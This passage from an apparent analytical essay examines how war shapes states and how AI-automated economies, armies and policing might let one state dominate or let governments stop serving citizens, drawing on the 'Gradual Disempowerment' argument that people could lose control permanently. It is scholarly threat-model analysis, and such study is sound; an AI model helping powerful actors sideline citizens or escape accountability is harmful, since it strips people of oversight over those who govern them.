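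The absence of fear can have the opposite effect, and Fazal cites Boaz Atzili's argument that secure borders let weak governments stay weak. Zaire's dictator, Mobutu Sese Seko, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to defend its borders. Sharman (2016) argues in *Sovereignty at the Extremes* that the survival of micro-states suggests today's international system is permissive. According to *States under Stress* (Cambridge University Press, 2026), Lebanon, Syria and Iraq have lasted through civil war and invasion partly because other governments continued to recognise them.

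War can also change the losers without destroying them. *Beyond Colonialism* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) summarises research that attributes differences between Latin American states to who won and lost their nineteenth-century wars. Paraguay lost one of the deadliest of these wars in 1870. Fazal counts the defeat as a state death, but Paraguay survived foreign occupation and still exists.

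A state's traits can spread even when it loses, because conquerors sometimes take ideas from the conquered. Grynaviski and Steinsson argue in *A bellicist theory of diffusion* that war spread institutions in medieval northern Europe by bringing rulers into contact. Norwegian and Danish kings who raided and conquered in England encountered a more developed state and learned from it.

Fear of renewed conquest would probably change states long before conquest eliminated many of them, though not necessarily for the better. A threatened government might build a more capable administration, but it might also copy a rival's surveillance, hand decisions to untested software or start a nuclear weapons programme. Other governments will have noticed that neither Venezuela nor Iran had nuclear weapons in 2026.

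### When one state wins

Selection among states would end if one state conquered or controlled all the others, because no rival could punish it for governing badly. Change would have to come from inside, through reform, revolt or a struggle among its rulers.

The nearest historical example is China in 221 BC, when the state of Qin conquered the last of its six main rivals. Qin had spent more than a century registering its people, taxing them and rewarding soldiers who killed enemies. These methods worked extremely well against other states but did not make Qin durable, and the dynasty collapsed in rebellion within about fifteen years. Its successors kept much of the administration but went for long periods without a rival of equal strength.

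Cederman and colleagues explain that Europe did not end up the same way because threatened states armed themselves, copied the leading state's methods or joined forces against it. These responses kept Napoleon and Hitler from uniting the continent permanently. They would fail against a state with a decisive advantage in AI if the others could neither catch up with it nor defeat it together.

If a single state won because it built the best AI first, its language, religion and form of government would spread along with its power, whether or not they had helped it win. Some smaller states might survive as clients, but which ones would depend on what the dominant state wanted from them.

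### What automated force would favour

In Tilly's account, rulers needed their subjects' money and men, and often had to offer something in return. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 in 1918, after millions had served in the First World War. Soldiers can also refuse orders. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed.

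Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could remove these sources of influence without any machine seizing power. States serve their citizens partly because they need their work, taxes and military service. If AI systems did the work and the fighting, a government could fund itself by taxing the companies that owned those systems. It would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and automated policing would make protest harder. States that kept spending heavily on their citizens might fall behind states that did not, so competition would push even reluctant governments the same way. The paper warns that people could lose control permanently.

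Suppose two fully automated economies each produce 100. The first spends 40 on its people and invests the other 60 in weapons and new machines, while the second spends 10 and invests 90. If defence is easy enough that an attacker needs three times the defender's forces, the first state is safe at first. But if those investments make the first economy grow by 12 per cent a year and the second by 18 per cent, the second will have three times as much to invest after about 13 years.

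The example assumes that the first state always spends 40 per cent on its people. If output grew tenfold, it could give them the same standard of living for 4 per cent. The states would then have 960 and 990 to invest, a difference of about 3 per cent. Treating people well would become a very small handicap, unless the people wanted land or energy that the machines also needed. This seriously weakens the claim that competition would force governments to abandon their citizens. It does not address the other half of the argument, that a government might have no reason to be generous even if it could easily afford to be.

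Oil states offer some evidence on that half, since their governments can live on oil revenue and tax their citizens lightly. Michael Ross finds in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil wealth has helped authoritarian governments stay in power, especially since the 1970s. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), having followed countries over much longer periods and found no general effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Qatar's rulers do not need their citizens' taxes but pay for generous benefits anyway. Both governments still need people as officials, police and soldiers, so neither case shows what a government would do under full automation.

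Citizens might also use AI to protect themselves. If they kept the vote and had capable systems of their own, they could watch officials more closely than they do now and tax the owners of the machines. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because an AI system that does what its user wants may still be used by a company or ministry whose aims differ from the public's. Citizens' success probably depends on whether they secure legal control over automated armies and revenue while governments still need their citizens.

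Foreign competition would put the most pressure on states that a rival could conquer. A country with a secure nuclear deterrent could spend more on its people than its rivals did and still survive. The threat of conquest would therefore be a weak justification if its government stopped serving them.
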